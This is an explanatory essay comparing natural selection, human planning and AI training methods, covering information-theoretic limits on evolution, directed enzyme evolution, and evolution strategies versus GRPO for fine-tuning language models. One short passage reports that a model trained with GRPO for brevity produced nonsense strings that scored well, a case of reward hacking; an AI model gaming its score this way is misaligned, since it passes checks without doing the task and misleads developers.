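Discarding half the population can gain at most one bit in the first round, because half of all random genomes would have survived too. In a genome of a million sites, the average site goes from 50 per cent good to 50.04 per cent. Later rounds can gain more than one bit each because they push the same sites further in the same direction, and the information in a small shift grows with the square of its size. The total is tens of bits by the tenth round and thousands by the hundredth.

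Worden replies that MacKay never properly defined the information he was counting, and that adding up good sites is absurdly unrealistic. Whether a protein works depends on how it folds, and folding is not a sum of separate contributions from each letter of DNA. A chain of chemical reactions in a cell fails if any one of its enzymes is missing. An eye or a brain likewise needs many parts that fit together. On this view, fitness is more like a product than a sum, because a single factor of zero makes the whole product zero.

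Worden illustrates the point with a trait that takes 40 bits to specify and raises fitness by 20 per cent, such as a new sense organ in a fish. An individual has about a one in a trillion chance of having the trait by luck, so it has to evolve in stages. Suppose there are ten stages of 4 bits, each adding 2 per cent to fitness. At the start of a stage, one individual in 16 has the right variant by chance, and the variant takes about 130 generations to spread to half the population. The ten stages take about 1,300 generations, an average of 0.03 bits per generation.

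But the stages take that long because in Worden's calculation they happen one after another. If the ten changes were useful separately, a population that mixes its genes could spread all of them at once, and the rate would be ten times higher. With a thousand such changes, it would be about 30 bits per generation. So the disagreement is largely about how much of adaptation consists of changes that help on their own rather than parts that are useless until others are in place. *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution*, a wiki summary of the dispute, adds that the square-root result requires random mating and perfect selection. In real populations, many fit individuals die by accident. Worden concedes that the mathematics in his 1995 paper was not rigorous.

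### A general bound

Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, prove a limit that does not depend on adding up good sites. They imagine evolution running many times from the same starting point, with selection and without it. The information that selection has put into the population is the divergence D between the two sets of possible outcomes. In one generation it can grow by at most

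*kNC* bits,

where *N* is the population size and *k* is 1 for asexual reproduction or 2 when selection acts on both parents. *C* measures how unequal fitness is:

*C* = Σ *x* *ŵ* log₂ *ŵ*.

The sum runs over the genetic types in the population. For each type, *x* is its share of the population and *ŵ* is its fitness divided by the average. If everyone is equally fit, *C* is zero and selection adds nothing. If half the population leaves no offspring and the members of the other half are equally fit, *C* is 1 bit.

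That single bit is also Worden's limit for a species with four offspring per pair, but here it is multiplied by the population size, because each generation has *N* births and selection influences the choice of parents at each one. In an asexual population of 10,000, the ceiling would be 10,000 bits per generation.

Few populations could get near this, because it requires selection to be weak at each site. Hledík and colleagues show why with a single new mutation. In a population of 100, a mutation with no effect on fitness has a 1 per cent chance of taking over. If selection let only the mutant breed, the mutation would be certain to take over within one generation. The gain and the cost *C* would both be log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits. Weak selection changes the mutation's chances only slightly, but it can gain up to *N* bits for each bit of cost. Strong selection is wasteful because much of it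 goes into making the mutation spread faster, and *D* measures only where the population ends up. This difference disappears in the models Kimura and Worden used, which leave out chance, so their limits were up to *N* times too strict.

Many weak effects can add up to a very improbable result. In one simulation, Hledík and colleagues gave each of 40 individuals a genome of 1,000 sites, at which a good variant multiplied fitness by 1.01. Mutation kept flipping sites at random. Once the population had settled, the good variant was present at a typical site roughly two-thirds of the time, compared with half without selection. The sites together held 88 bits of information, though none held more than a tenth of a bit. Maintaining those 88 bits required variation in fitness with a standard deviation of only about 4 per cent.

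This simulation weakens part of Worden's objection, since fitness in it is a product and selection still works very efficiently. Multiplying many numbers close to 1 is much like adding small amounts. The simulation doesn't test his point about parts that are useless alone, because every good variant in it helps regardless of what the other sites contain.

Mixing genes through recombination helps a population keep information as well as gain it. Selection must keep removing new harmful mutations to preserve the information gained in earlier rounds. Hledík and colleagues cite a result by Watkins that, without recombination, a population can hold only on the order of ln(*N*)/*μ* bits however strong the selection, where *μ* is the mutation rate per site. Even with recombination, very strong selection does badly because it removes useful variation at other sites.

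For a population of 10,000 humans with a *C* of only 0.03, the bound is 600 bits per generation. At that rate, a million generations would be enough to specify a tenth of the genome. Hledík and colleagues doubt that anything like this happened, because some selection was probably strong and some was later reversed. One bit per generation is therefore not a universal limit, though it may be a reasonable guess for organisms that do not mix their genes, and perhaps for complex organs whose parts have to evolve in sequence.

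A population can gain many bits in total while any one trait changes slowly. *A geometric speed limit for acceleration by natural selection in evolutionary processes* (Hoshino, Nagayama and colleagues, 2023) derives a limit for single traits. A trait's average, measured in standard deviations of that trait, can change no faster than the standard deviation of the variants' net growth rates. If that standard deviation is 5 per cent per generation, no trait's average can move by more than about a twentieth of the trait's standard deviation per generation. When selection outweighs mutation, a second limit is often tighter. It depends, as in Price's equation, on how closely the trait is correlated with growth.

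### What bits leave out

Bits measure how improbable a result is, and two equally improbable results can have very different effects on the world. Finding Dawkins's phrase takes 133 bits, as does finding a random 28-character password made from the same 27 symbols, but the password might open the control system of a power station. A choice between two equally likely options is worth at most one bit, even if the choice is whether to launch a missile.

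The measure doesn't reflect the size of an effect because it depends only on the order of the outcomes. In MacDermott's example, the best of eight outcomes scores one bit more than the second best, whether the difference between them is a penny or a thousand lives.

The number of bits also doesn't measure how hard the result was to reach. A comment on *Measuring Optimization Power* gives the example of checkers, where a computer program can now play provably correct moves from the standard opening position. The program produces these moves mechanically, but they are just as improbable as if a person had found them by hard thought. Bits don't measure how many candidates had to be tried, either. A planner that can observe its situation before acting may get a 20-bit result at the first attempt, whereas picking the best of *n* would take nearly three million candidates.

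## What does planning add to trial and error?

Planning can save trials in five ways. A planner can reject bad options without building them, change several parts at once, accept a temporary loss, work out which part caused a failure, and carry knowledge from one problem to another. All of these require a model of how the world works, so the number of trials saved depends on how good the model is.

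### Rejecting bad options without building them

Testing designs in a model takes fewer resources than building them, and the model doesn't have to be very accurate to be useful. Suppose the quality of possible designs follows a bell curve, and a simulator's scores have a correlation of 0.5 with real quality. An engineer simulates 1,000 designs and builds only the one with the highest score. That score is about 3.24 standard deviations above average. Because the correlation is 0.5, the design's real quality is on average half as far above the mean, or about 1.62 standard deviations. Without the simulator, the engineer would have to build and test about twelve random designs to do as well.

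### Changing several parts at once

A jump function, which computer scientists use to study search programs, is like a machine with 100 switches. The machine works better with each switch turned on, until only *k* are still off. Turning on only some of those *k* makes it work much worse, but turning on all of them makes it work best.

A simple blind program copies the current setting, flips each switch with a probability of 1 in 100, and keeps the copy if it is at least as good. It throws away every partial solution, so the last *k* switches must all flip in the same copy while the others stay as they are. The chance of this is

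(1/100)^*k* × (99/100)^(100 − *k*).

The expected wait is one divided by that chance, as *Lower Bounds from Fitness Levels Made Easy* (2021) explains. The table compares this wait with the work of two planners. The first has a simulator that can score any setting but doesn't know which switches matter, so it tries every set of *k*. The second understands how the switches work together.

| Switches that must change together | Random copies needed, on average | Settings to simulate, at most | Changes by a designer who understands the machine |
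|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 270 | 100 | 1 |
| 2 | 27,000 | 4,950 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.7 million | 161,700 | 3 |
| 5 | 26 billion | 75 million | 5 |
| 10 | 2.5 × 10^20 | 1.7 × 10^13 | 10 |

At a million settings a second, ten switches would take the blind program about 8 million years and the planner with the simulator up to 200 days. Even with the simulator, search time still rises steeply as *k* grows, and only the designer who understands the machine avoids this.

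Some blind programs do much better than the simple one. With *n* switches, the simple program needs at least about *n*^*k* copies. *The Runtime of the Compact Genetic Algorithm on Jump Functions* (2019) describes a program that recombines its candidates and needs on the order of *n*^(*k*−1) log *n*. *Lazy Parameter Tuning and Control* (2021) reports that, for small *k*, programs that learn which settings are common among good candidates need only about *n* log *n*. This works because turning switches on helps nearly everywhere else in the problem, and the best setting lies in the same direction. The programs have learned a crude model, which would mislead them if the best setting lay in another direction.

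Natural populations also have an advantage over the simple program, since an animal with a partial solution may live long enough to have descendants that complete it. Weissman, Desai and colleagues (2009), in *The rate at which asexual populations cross fitness valleys*, calculate the wait for *k* mutations that help only in combination. If every incomplete set lowers fitness by δ, the wait is roughly

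(1/(*Nμs*)) × (δ/*μ*)^(*k* − 1) generations,

where *N* is the population size, *μ* the mutation rate for each part and *s* the advantage of the full set. Take a population of 10 million, a mutation rate of one in 100 million, an advantage of 3 per cent and a cost of 1 per cent. One mutation takes about 330 generations, two take 330 million, and three take 330 trillion. If incomplete sets do no harm, two take only about 600,000 generations and three about 26 million, because carriers of the first mutation can become numerous by chance.

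These figures assume that the mutations must occur in one particular order. *The pace of evolution across fitness valleys* (Gokhale, Iwasa and colleagues, 2010) shows that evolution is faster when they can occur in any order. But three mutations have only six possible orders, so this shortens the wait by a factor of six at most, while each further harmful step multiplies it by a million.

Selection can gradually produce machinery whose parts all depend on one another, as Yudkowsky (2013) explains in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. Part A is useful alone, and part B is useful once A is present. Later, A changes into a better version that works only with B. Removing either part now breaks the machine, although no step required two changes at once. The difficulty for selection therefore depends on how many parts had to change together, which may be one even for a very intricate organ.

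Some designs seem to lack useful halfway stages. Yudkowsky's example is the freely rotating wheel, which has evolved only a handful of times, including in ATP synthase, a molecule that cells use to make their chemical fuel. A wheel of living tissue is much harder to reach in small steps, whereas an engineer can imagine the wheel and axle together. Evolution can also search for a long time when there is no such gap. Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues (2014) found in *The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation* that the time adaptation takes often grows exponentially with the length of the genetic sequence involved, even when selection favours improvements over a broad region.

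### Accepting a temporary loss

A company may spend three years building a factory that earns nothing until it opens. Natural selection can't favor a trait for its future benefits, because it acts only on present fitness. Gokhale and colleagues note that a population at a local fitness peak can't leave it by selection alone.

A population can leave a local fitness peak by luck. Under Gokhale and colleagues' formula, a mutation that lowers fitness by 10 per cent has about a three in a million chance of taking over a population of 100, compared with one in a hundred for a mutation with no effect on fitness. In a population of 1,000, the harmful mutation has essentially no chance. Large populations have to rely on a rare lineage with the harmful mutation acquiring the next mutation before the lineage dies out.

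A changing environment can make it easier for a population to cross a fitness valley. *Crossing a fitness valley in a changing environment* (Esser and Kraut, 2025) models a population whose conditions alternate, as they do with the seasons or with doses of a drug. One of the intermediate mutants is unfit on average but multiplies during one phase, which gives the next mutation more chances to occur and greatly shortens the wait. Bursts of mutation can also help, according to *Punctuated mutagenesis promotes multi-step evolutionary adaptation in human cancers*, which models tumours that acquire several changes in quick succession. In both cases the population benefits from good timing that it did not plan, whereas a planner can store resources for a bad year or wait for a good one.

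### Finding the cause and reusing the answer

When an animal dies young, the death counts against all of its genes, including the good ones. Selection can separate good genes from bad only statistically, over many individuals. In one of Lenski's flasks, a useless red colour spread to the whole population because the red cells happened to carry a useful mutation as well.

An engineer can often isolate the cause of a failure. Suppose one of a machine's 100 parts is faulty, and the engineer can test any group of parts separately. Testing half of the remaining candidates each time will find the fault in at most seven tests. Replacing parts one by one in random order and testing the whole machine after each replacement would take about 50 tests on average.

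The industrial production of ammonia, the basis of most fertiliser, is a real example. In 1909 the chemist Alwin Mittasch, at the German company BASF, was looking for a cheap catalyst, a substance that speeds up a reaction. A sample of Swedish iron ore worked far better than pure iron. Mittasch suspected that impurities in the ore caused this, so the team added possible impurities to pure iron and measured the results. Small amounts of alumina and potassium accounted for most of the improvement.

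BASF knew that the search was worth starting because the chemist Fritz Haber had used thermodynamics to calculate which temperatures and pressures could produce a useful amount of ammonia. Thermodynamics grew out of work on steam engines, but people can also apply its equations to fertiliser because they know what the equations describe. A species inherits solutions without any such description, and apart from microbes, which often exchange genes, it rarely acquires a solution from an unrelated species. Octopuses and vertebrates, for example, had to evolve their camera-like eyes separately.

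### How much is it worth to look first?

Planning usually begins with assessing the situation. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (Touchette and Lloyd, 2000) proves a limit on how much this assessment can help.

The theorem concerns a controller, which can be a person or a device, acting on a system whose state is uncertain. Entropy measures that uncertainty in bits. Let *X* be the state of the system beforehand and *C* the action the controller chooses. The mutual information I(*X*;*C*) is the number of bits that the choice of action reveals about the state. It is zero if the controller acts without looking. The theorem is

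ΔH(looking) ≤ ΔH(not looking) + I(*X*;*C*).

The left side is the entropy that a controller removes when it observes the system first. The first term on the right is the most entropy that any fixed action could remove from any starting distribution (Touchette and Lloyd 2004, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*). Each bit of information the controller observes therefore lets it remove at most one extra bit of entropy.

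In the proof, observation lowers the controller's uncertainty by I(*X*;*C*) bits on average. The controller then acts, and no action can remove more of the remaining uncertainty than the first term.

Suppose a controller's goal is to have a switch off. The switch is equally likely to be on or off, and the controller can only flip it or leave it alone. Without looking, either action leaves the odds at 50–50, so the first term is zero. If the controller looks, it gains one bit of information and can turn the switch off every time, which removes one bit of entropy. With a sensor that is wrong 10 per cent of the time, looking provides only 0.53 bits, and the controller removes the same amount of entropy. But if the controller had a reset button that always turned the switch off, it wouldn't need to look.

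Conversely, a controller that removes more entropy than any fixed action could must have information about its surroundings. *Proof Explained* applies this point to the study of agents. Having such information doesn't make a controller a planner, since a thermostat has it too. Blind selection also differs from the controller that acts without observing its surroundings, because selection gets information from which variants survive, though only after those variants exist.

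The theorem is also limited because it measures only uncertainty. A controller that reliably turns the switch on when it should be off removes as much entropy as one that sets it correctly.

It also says little about problems with many steps. Bania (2019), in *Information based approach to stochastic control problems*, calls the multi-step version very weak, because adding up the information used at each step does not give a limit that holds for every strategy. What a controller learned earlier can affect its later choices. In one of Bania's examples, a controller has two pushes to move an object one metre to a target, but doesn't know whether its controls are reversed. If both possibilities are equally likely and it can't observe the result of the first push, the best it can do on average is not to move the object. If it can observe the result, any first push, even one in the wrong direction,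 will reveal which way the controls work, and the second can put the object exactly on the target.

### The costs of planning

Finding the best plan can take more effort than it saves. Bania notes that the computation needed for dynamic programming, the standard exact method, grows exponentially with the number of steps and variables. A problem with ten options at each of ten steps already has ten billion possible sequences. Planners therefore use approximations, which may miss the best plan.

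A wrong model is a more serious problem. In the simulator example, the engineer expected a design 3.24 standard deviations above average and got 1.62, because choosing the highest score favors designs that the simulator overrates. If the correlation between simulated and real quality were only 0.3, the thousand simulations would be worth slightly less than building and testing four random designs, and if it were zero, they would be worth nothing.

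Trial and error needs no model, so it can't go wrong because of a bad one. A test in the real world includes every relevant cause, whether or not anybody has thought of it. This makes trial and error attractive when tests are easy to run, failures do little harm and theory is poor.

### Enzymes by evolution and by design

For a long time, chemists could not reliably predict how changing the sequence of an enzyme, a protein that speeds up a chemical reaction, would affect its performance. The chemical engineer Frances Arnold relied mostly on mutation and selection instead, and later shared a Nobel Prize for this work. Chen and Arnold (1993), in *Tuning the activity of an enzyme for unusual environments*, started with a protein-cutting enzyme that works badly in a strong organic solvent. They randomly mutated its gene, tested the resulting enzymes, and repeated the process from the best ones.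 The final version was 256 times as efficient as the original in 60 per cent solvent.

Directed evolution is a form of artificial selection in which chemists choose the starting enzyme and the test, but don't need to know why a mutation helps. It can also improve deliberate designs. Röthlisberger, Khersonsky and colleagues (2008), in *Kemp elimination catalysts by computational enzyme design*, designed enzymes for a reaction that no known natural enzyme had evolved to carry out. These enzymes worked only weakly, but directed evolution then made one of them more than 200 times as efficient.

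AI has since given designers much better models. In *Computational design of serine hydrolases*, Lauko, Pellock and colleagues (2025) used one program to generate new proteins around a rough description of the site where the reaction happens, and another to check whether that site would keep the right shape at each stage of the reaction. They found working enzymes after testing relatively few candidates in the laboratory, and the best were about as efficient as a typical natural enzyme. Some had overall shapes that no natural enzyme of this type has.

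AI can also help directed evolution when several parts must change together. In *Active learning-assisted directed evolution*, Yang, Lal and colleagues (2025) wanted to change five interacting positions in an enzyme, with 3.2 million possible combinations. After each round of tests, they trained a model on the results and used it to choose which combinations to try next. In three rounds, the yield of the desired product rose from 12 to 93 per cent.

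Enzymes are therefore a fairly clean test of when planning helps, because the chemistry stayed the same while the models improved. Between 1993 and 2025, design went from clearly worse than directed evolution to a serious alternative. The new programs still generate and reject many candidates, but mostly inside a computer. Much of their ability comes from training on natural proteins, so design also draws on billions of years of blind search.

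### How blind is human invention?

Yudkowsky argues that human engineers should generally reach a given improvement more easily than natural selection does, because they can use foresight and abstract knowledge to get past points where blind search gets stuck.

One reply, in the spirit of Campbell's theory, is that this comparison idealises the engineer. Real inventors try many things that fail, and people later remember the one that worked. Mittasch's team had Haber's calculations and a good guess about impurities, but still ran about 6,500 tests on some 2,500 materials between 1909 and 1912.

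Technology can also improve without anyone understanding it better. Derex, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019), in *Causal understanding is not necessary for the improvement of culturally evolving technology*, asked people to position weights on a wheel to make it roll down a track as fast as possible. Each participant had five attempts and could see the previous participant's last two wheels. The wheels became faster from one person to the next, but later participants were no better at predicting which of two wheels would be faster. However, the participants worked only briefly on an unfamiliar puzzle, and an engineer could have calculated where to put the weights.

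Inventors do rely on trial and error as often as the reply says, but they are still faster than evolution. Mittasch ran 6,500 tests, whereas in the population of 10 million described earlier, a single useful mutation takes about 330 generations, or more than three billion births, to appear and survive. The comparison is a little unfair to evolution, because each birth tests thousands of genes at once. But Mittasch's tests were much better chosen than random mutations, because he already knew the range of temperatures and pressures from theory and had a clue from the iron ore about what to add.

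Arnold chose random mutation deliberately because she judged the available theory too weak, so its success where design had not worked isn't a clear exception to Yudkowsky's claim. A planner can use blind search if it has the resources to run the trials, but blind selection can't switch to planning when trials require too many resources, unless it has already produced something that plans.

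## How does evolutionary search compare with gradient-based training?

Neural networks allow a cleaner comparison than enzymes or ammonia because researchers can train the same network on the same task with or without calculating which changes will help. A network is a long chain of simple calculations with adjustable numbers called parameters. Large language models have billions of them.

### Two ways to train the same network

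Gradient training uses calculus to find how much a small change in each parameter would raise or lower the score. A program runs the network on some examples, computes the score, and then works backwards through the network's calculations to get the gradient, which has one number per parameter. It then moves every parameter a little in the direction that improves the score. According to *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (Salimans, Ho and colleagues, 2017), skipping the backward pass saves about two thirds of the computation, so the whole gradient takes about as much computation as three evaluations of the network. For a model with seven billion parameters, getting the same information by changing one parameter at a time would take seven billion evaluations.

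Evolution strategies do without the backward pass. In each round, the program makes *N* copies of the network, adds random noise to every parameter of each copy, and scores the copies. It then moves the original network, the parent, by a weighted average of the noise. In the version that Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, the update rule is

θ_new = θ + (α/*N*) Σ *Z*ᵢεᵢ.

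Here θ is the parent's list of parameters and α sets the step size. The noise in copy *i* is σεᵢ, where εᵢ is a list of random draws from a bell curve and σ sets how far the copies differ from the parent. *Z*ᵢ is the copy's score, measured in standard deviations above or below the copies' average.

For example, a network might have two parameters and two copies. The first copy has noise (1, −0.5) and scores 60, and the second has noise (−0.3, 0.8) and scores 50. Their *Z* values are 1 and −1, so the parent moves by α/2 times (1.3, −1.3), towards the better copy's noise and away from the worse copy's. The program then throws both copies away.

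The noise is as blind as genetic mutation, but averaging makes the method more like a rough form of gradient training than its name suggests. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, prove that in very large networks the update, averaged over all possible noise, approaches the true gradient if the noise is small enough. With a limited number of copies, the update only estimates the gradient, often very poorly.

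### Why the number of parameters matters

Random noise in a large network points almost entirely in directions that have nothing to do with the task. Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, calculate how much of each update is useful. In their simplest model, the parent moves a distance α along the gradient and a distance of about

α√(*d*/*N*)

at right angles to it, where *d* is the number of parameters. With seven billion parameters and 30 copies, the irrelevant movement is about 15,000 times the useful movement.

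Irrelevant movement does no harm where the score is flat. It does harm where parameters are already close to their best values, because the score then curves downwards in every direction. Suppose the curvature is *q* in all *d* directions and the slope along the gradient is *G*. The expected gain from one update is then roughly

α*G* − α²*dq*/(2*N*).

With the best choice of α, a step of evolution strategies gains *G*²*N*/(2*dq*), whereas the best step along the exact gradient gains *G*²/(2*q*). Evolution strategies therefore need about *d*/*N* times as many steps. Since each step takes *N* evaluations, they need about *d* evaluations to match one gradient step.

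This agrees with a classical result by Yurii Nesterov and Vladimir Spokoiny, which Salimans and colleagues cite. For general non-smooth problems, the number of steps gradient-free search needs can grow in proportion to the number of parameters. For a long time, this made evolution strategies look hopeless for large models.

However, if the score is curved in only *r* of the *d* directions, then *r* replaces *d* in the calculation, and the other parameters can drift without consequence. Salimans and colleagues give the example of a model that receives every input twice. This doubles the number of parameters but makes the problem no harder, and evolution strategies solve it just as fast once the step sizes are adjusted.

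Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model for a particular task, seems to be a case of this kind. *Neural Thickets* (Gan and Isola, 2026) cites a finding that a language model can learn mathematical reasoning through changes to only 13 parameters, and evidence that a few directions account for most of the possible improvement in fine-tuning. If so, the search is much easier than a language model's billions of parameters would suggest.

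### From video games to language models

In 2017, Salimans and colleagues revived interest in evolution strategies by using them to train networks that played Atari games and controlled simulated robots. On most of the Atari games, their method matched the final performance of A3C, a standard gradient-based method, but used three to ten times as much data. With about equal computation, it did better than A3C on 23 games and worse on 28.

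The main advantage of evolutionary search was that many computers could share the work. Each computer had the others' random noise in advance, so it had to send them only a score instead of a full gradient. One 18-core machine took about 11 hours to teach a simulated humanoid to walk, and 1,440 cores took ten minutes.

Games are a favourable test for evolution strategies because a program usually cannot calculate a gradient through the game itself. Gradient-based reinforcement learning instead tries random actions and uses a gradient to make the successful ones more likely. This is also trial and error, but it varies the actions rather than the parameters. In a long game, it is hard to tell which of thousands of actions earned the points. Evolution strategies avoid this problem because each copy keeps the same parameters for the whole game.

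The same is true of language models that receive a score only for a complete answer. Qiu and colleagues, mostly at Cognizant AI Lab, applied evolution strategies to all the parameters of such models, up to eight billion, using only 30 copies per round. Earlier experiments had often used 10,000 copies or more on networks a thousand times smaller.

Their main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, given 100, 50, 6 and 3, it can reach 950 with 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. They compared evolution strategies with two standard reinforcement learning methods, PPO and GRPO. GRPO has the model write several answers to each question and makes the better-than-average ones more likely. PPO usually judges answers against a second network's predictions instead.

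All the methods trained on 200 puzzles with the same total number of evaluations, and were then tested on 2,000 others. Evolution strategies ran for 500 rounds with the same settings for every model, while the researchers chose the best of four settings for PPO and GRPO on each model. Qwen-2.5-3B, a model with three billion parameters, solved 10.0 per cent of the puzzles before training. It solved 20.1 per cent after training with PPO, 32.5 per cent with the better of two versions of GRPO, and 60.5 per cent with evolution strategies. Evolution strategies also came first on the other six models, though by only 2.3 percentage points on the smallest Llama model.

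Qiu and colleagues also trained a model to give short answers. The model sometimes produced short strings of nonsense symbols, which scored well for brevity, when trained with GRPO but not when trained with evolution strategies. The training set contained only two questions, so this result is weak evidence that evolution strategies are less prone to exploiting a faulty score.

### What later comparisons found

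Later results are much closer. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, used Qiu and colleagues' code for evolution strategies but a different implementation of GRPO. GRPO won seven of their eight comparisons, usually by less than five points. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, found that evolution strategies run for 300 rounds did slightly better than GRPO on all four tasks. When Sarkar and colleagues ran both methods on the same hardware for the same time, evolution strategies did better, partly because they need less memory, so one chip could generate 1,024 answers at once instead of 64.

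| Comparison on Countdown | Model | GRPO | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues | Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 14.8% | 37.3% |
| Abdi and colleagues | Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 56.4% | 53.0% |
| Qiu and colleagues | Llama-3.2-1B | 14.5% | 16.8% |
| Abdi and colleagues | Llama-3.2-1B | 37.6% | 15.2% |
| Qiu and colleagues | Qwen-2.5-3B | 32.5% | 60.5% |
| Hoy and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | 74.5% | 78.6% |
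| Sarkar and colleagues | RWKV-7 1.5B | 23% | 35% |

In the Llama-3.2-1B rows, both groups got nearly the same result from evolution strategies, but Abdi and colleagues' GRPO result was more than twice the other group's. The groups measured accuracy somewhat differently, since Abdi and colleagues report the peak during training. Even so, GRPO runs that were far from the best possible probably account for a good deal of the large margins in the 2025 experiments.

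Evolution strategies and gradient-based training score almost the same on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. *DART-ES* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports averages over five models of 72.07 per cent for ordinary evolution strategies, 73.26 for GRPO, a gradient-based method, and 73.53 for a version of evolution strategies that puts more emphasis on difficult problems.

Two methods can reach similar scores while changing the model very differently. Hoy and colleagues found that training on Countdown with evolution strategies moved the parameters 87 times as far as training with GRPO. Most of this movement was a random walk, whose length they calculate as α√(*dT*/*N*), where *d* is the number of parameters and *T* is the number of rounds. With four billion parameters and their settings, the formula gives about 87 units, and the measured distance was 87.28.

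The drift can damage other abilities. When Hoy and colleagues trained a model on four tasks in turn, its accuracy on a general knowledge test fell from 77.5 to 73.8 per cent with evolution strategies and rose to 78.3 with GRPO, though evolution strategies scored higher on a test of following instructions. Abdi and colleagues saw a clearer loss. Their model had almost stopped improving at Countdown after about 200 rounds, but its score on an older test of common sense kept falling, eventually by about 10 per cent. The directions that are irrelevant to one task evidently matter for others, so measuring only Countdown would miss the damage.

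### Better parents from worse copies

Dailey and colleagues, from the same laboratory as Qiu, found that evolution strategies can improve a model even when all of its offspring are worse than it is. Selection normally needs some offspring that are better than their parent. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model on small Sudoku puzzles and on Countdown, with 30 offspring per round. Many offspring scored better than the parent early on, but later all 30 scored worse for long stretches of training, and the parent still kept improving.

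An invented example with their settings, in which α is half of σ, shows how this can happen. Suppose the parent scores 80. The noise disturbs many parameters that were already well adjusted, which lowers every copy's score by about 10 points. Each copy also moves slightly along or against the gradient by chance, which typically adds or subtracts 2 points. Most copies then score between 66 and 74, and none comes near 80.

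The update subtracts the average score, so the 10 points that every copy lost don't affect it. It depends only on the difference between copies that moved in the useful direction and copies that moved against it. Movement along the gradient adds up across the copies, because those that moved the wrong way get negative weights. The rest of the noise differs from copy to copy and largely cancels out. Averaging 30 copies makes it about 5.5 times shorter, and the smaller step size halves what is left. The damage grows with the square of the distance, so it falls by a factor of about 120, from 10 points to less than 0.1. The movement along the gradient gains about 1 point, so the new parent scores nearly 81.

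Selection that has to keep a living offspring could not make this step. The best of the 30 copies scores about 74, so replacing the parent with it would make the population worse, and keeping the parent until something better appeared would leave the score at 80. No copy occupied the new parent's position, and finding it requires a record of the noise added to all 30 copies, including the worst. In nature, an organism that dies without offspring leaves no such record. Sexual reproduction comes closest to averaging, but both parents must have survived with their mutations.

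Smaller mutations would let some offspring beat the parent, but Dailey and colleagues found that they made training much slower. Even tiny parameter changes make a model's accuracy jump unpredictably, and when the mutated copies are nearly identical, these jumps hide the differences between good and bad directions. Larger mutations make those differences easier to detect, although they also make every copy worse. Ordinary selection works only if some offspring beat the parent, so it has to use small mutations even when larger ones would provide better information.

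Dailey and colleagues also tried picking the best of the 30 copies and moving the parent a short distance towards it. The parent improved, but considerably less than with the full average. Natural selection could not do even this, because it requires shrinking the winning mutation to a size that nobody had tested.

Averaging can also work without a pretrained model on a small, easy problem. The same effect appeared in a network with 60,000 parameters that learned to recognise handwritten digits from a random starting point, with only 16 copies per round.

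### What the starting point contributes

Building a language model from scratch is much harder than fine-tuning one. Developers first pretrain the model by gradient descent on a vast amount of text, adjusting its parameters to predict each next word. Gradient descent has a large advantage at this stage because the program can calculate exactly how every parameter affected every prediction. The fine-tuning experiments all began after pretraining.

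Sarkar and colleagues pretrained a small language model with evolution strategies alone. With 1,048,576 copies per step, it predicted text slightly better than a gradient-trained model of similar depth and width that saw the same amount of data per step, but it took about 180 times as many GPU-hours. The two models had different designs, so this comparison of the methods is inexact. The evolved model used only whole-number arithmetic, for which ordinary gradients do not exist, and evolution strategies may suit such networks. Training with only two copies per step worked much less well, and nobody in these experiments pretrained a large language model with 30 copies.

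Gan and Isola show that random search can work well when it starts from a pretrained model. They make up to 5,000 versions of the model by adding random noise to its parameters, keep the 50 that do best on a small set of questions, and let those versions vote on each answer. They do this in a single round and don't average the parameters. On Llama-3.1-8B, this raised Countdown accuracy from 10.8 to 63.6 per cent, slightly above the 61.2 per cent that Qiu and colleagues reached with evolution strategies, although voting requires 50 answers to every question. The same procedure barely improved networks without pretraining, whatever their size, and failed on a small pretrained model with 100 million parameters.

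Selection cannot have put much knowledge into these models. The noise is random, so the only information about the task comes from choosing which 50 of the 5,000 versions to keep. There are about 2^400 ways to make that choice, so it supplies at most 400 bits, about as much as 50 characters of text. That is enough to bring out an ability the model already has, but not to teach it arithmetic and English.

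Some of the improvement came from formatting rather than reasoning. Gan and Isola broke down one model's gains on GSM8K and found that 19.0 percentage points came from answers that had been correct before but in the wrong format, while 12.3 points came from problems that the original model had got wrong. GRPO's gains also came partly from formatting.

Gan and Isola conclude that many small changes to a large pretrained model's parameters each make it better at some task. Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced the gains but found a simpler explanation. They left every parameter unchanged and gave each version of the model a fixed random preference for some words or word fragments over others. On most reasoning tasks, this did as well as changing the parameters when followed by the same selection and voting. On a set of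 competition mathematics problems, it raised one model's accuracy from 63.3 to 81.3 per cent, while the same number of random parameter changes raised it to 74.7 per cent.

For strong models, even selection was often unnecessary. Dufour and colleagues had an unaltered seven-billion-parameter model answer each Countdown puzzle many times and took the most common answer. This raised its accuracy from 66.6 to 92.1 per cent, about as high as with selected random changes. Weaker models benefited from selection because it removed versions that gave unreliable answers.

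These experiments suggest that Countdown is a poor measure of how much new ability a search method can create. Much of the apparent power of blind search in language models comes from the starting point, because gradient training has already produced most of the ability and many small changes to the trained model bring it out. The experiments do not show that evolution strategies merely reformat answers or take votes, since their final model answers each question once.

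## How much faster is evolution when the variants are learned or designed?

Variation can be less blind than random noise or genetic mutation. Organisms and machines that learn may pass on what they have learned (Lamarckian inheritance), and a language model can write new versions of a program much as a programmer would. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) uses a simple mathematical model to compare how fast such processes are with how fast selection is alone.

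### A population in a changed environment

Their model is easiest to follow with a plant whose seeds suit either wet years or dry ones. In a wet year only the wet-year seeds leave offspring, *m* each, and in a dry year only the others do. Wet years occur with probability *p*, and a share *f* of a lineage's seeds are the wet-year kind. The lineage therefore grows by a factor of *mf* in wet years and *m*(1 − *f*) in dry ones. Its long-run growth depends on the average logarithm of these factors:

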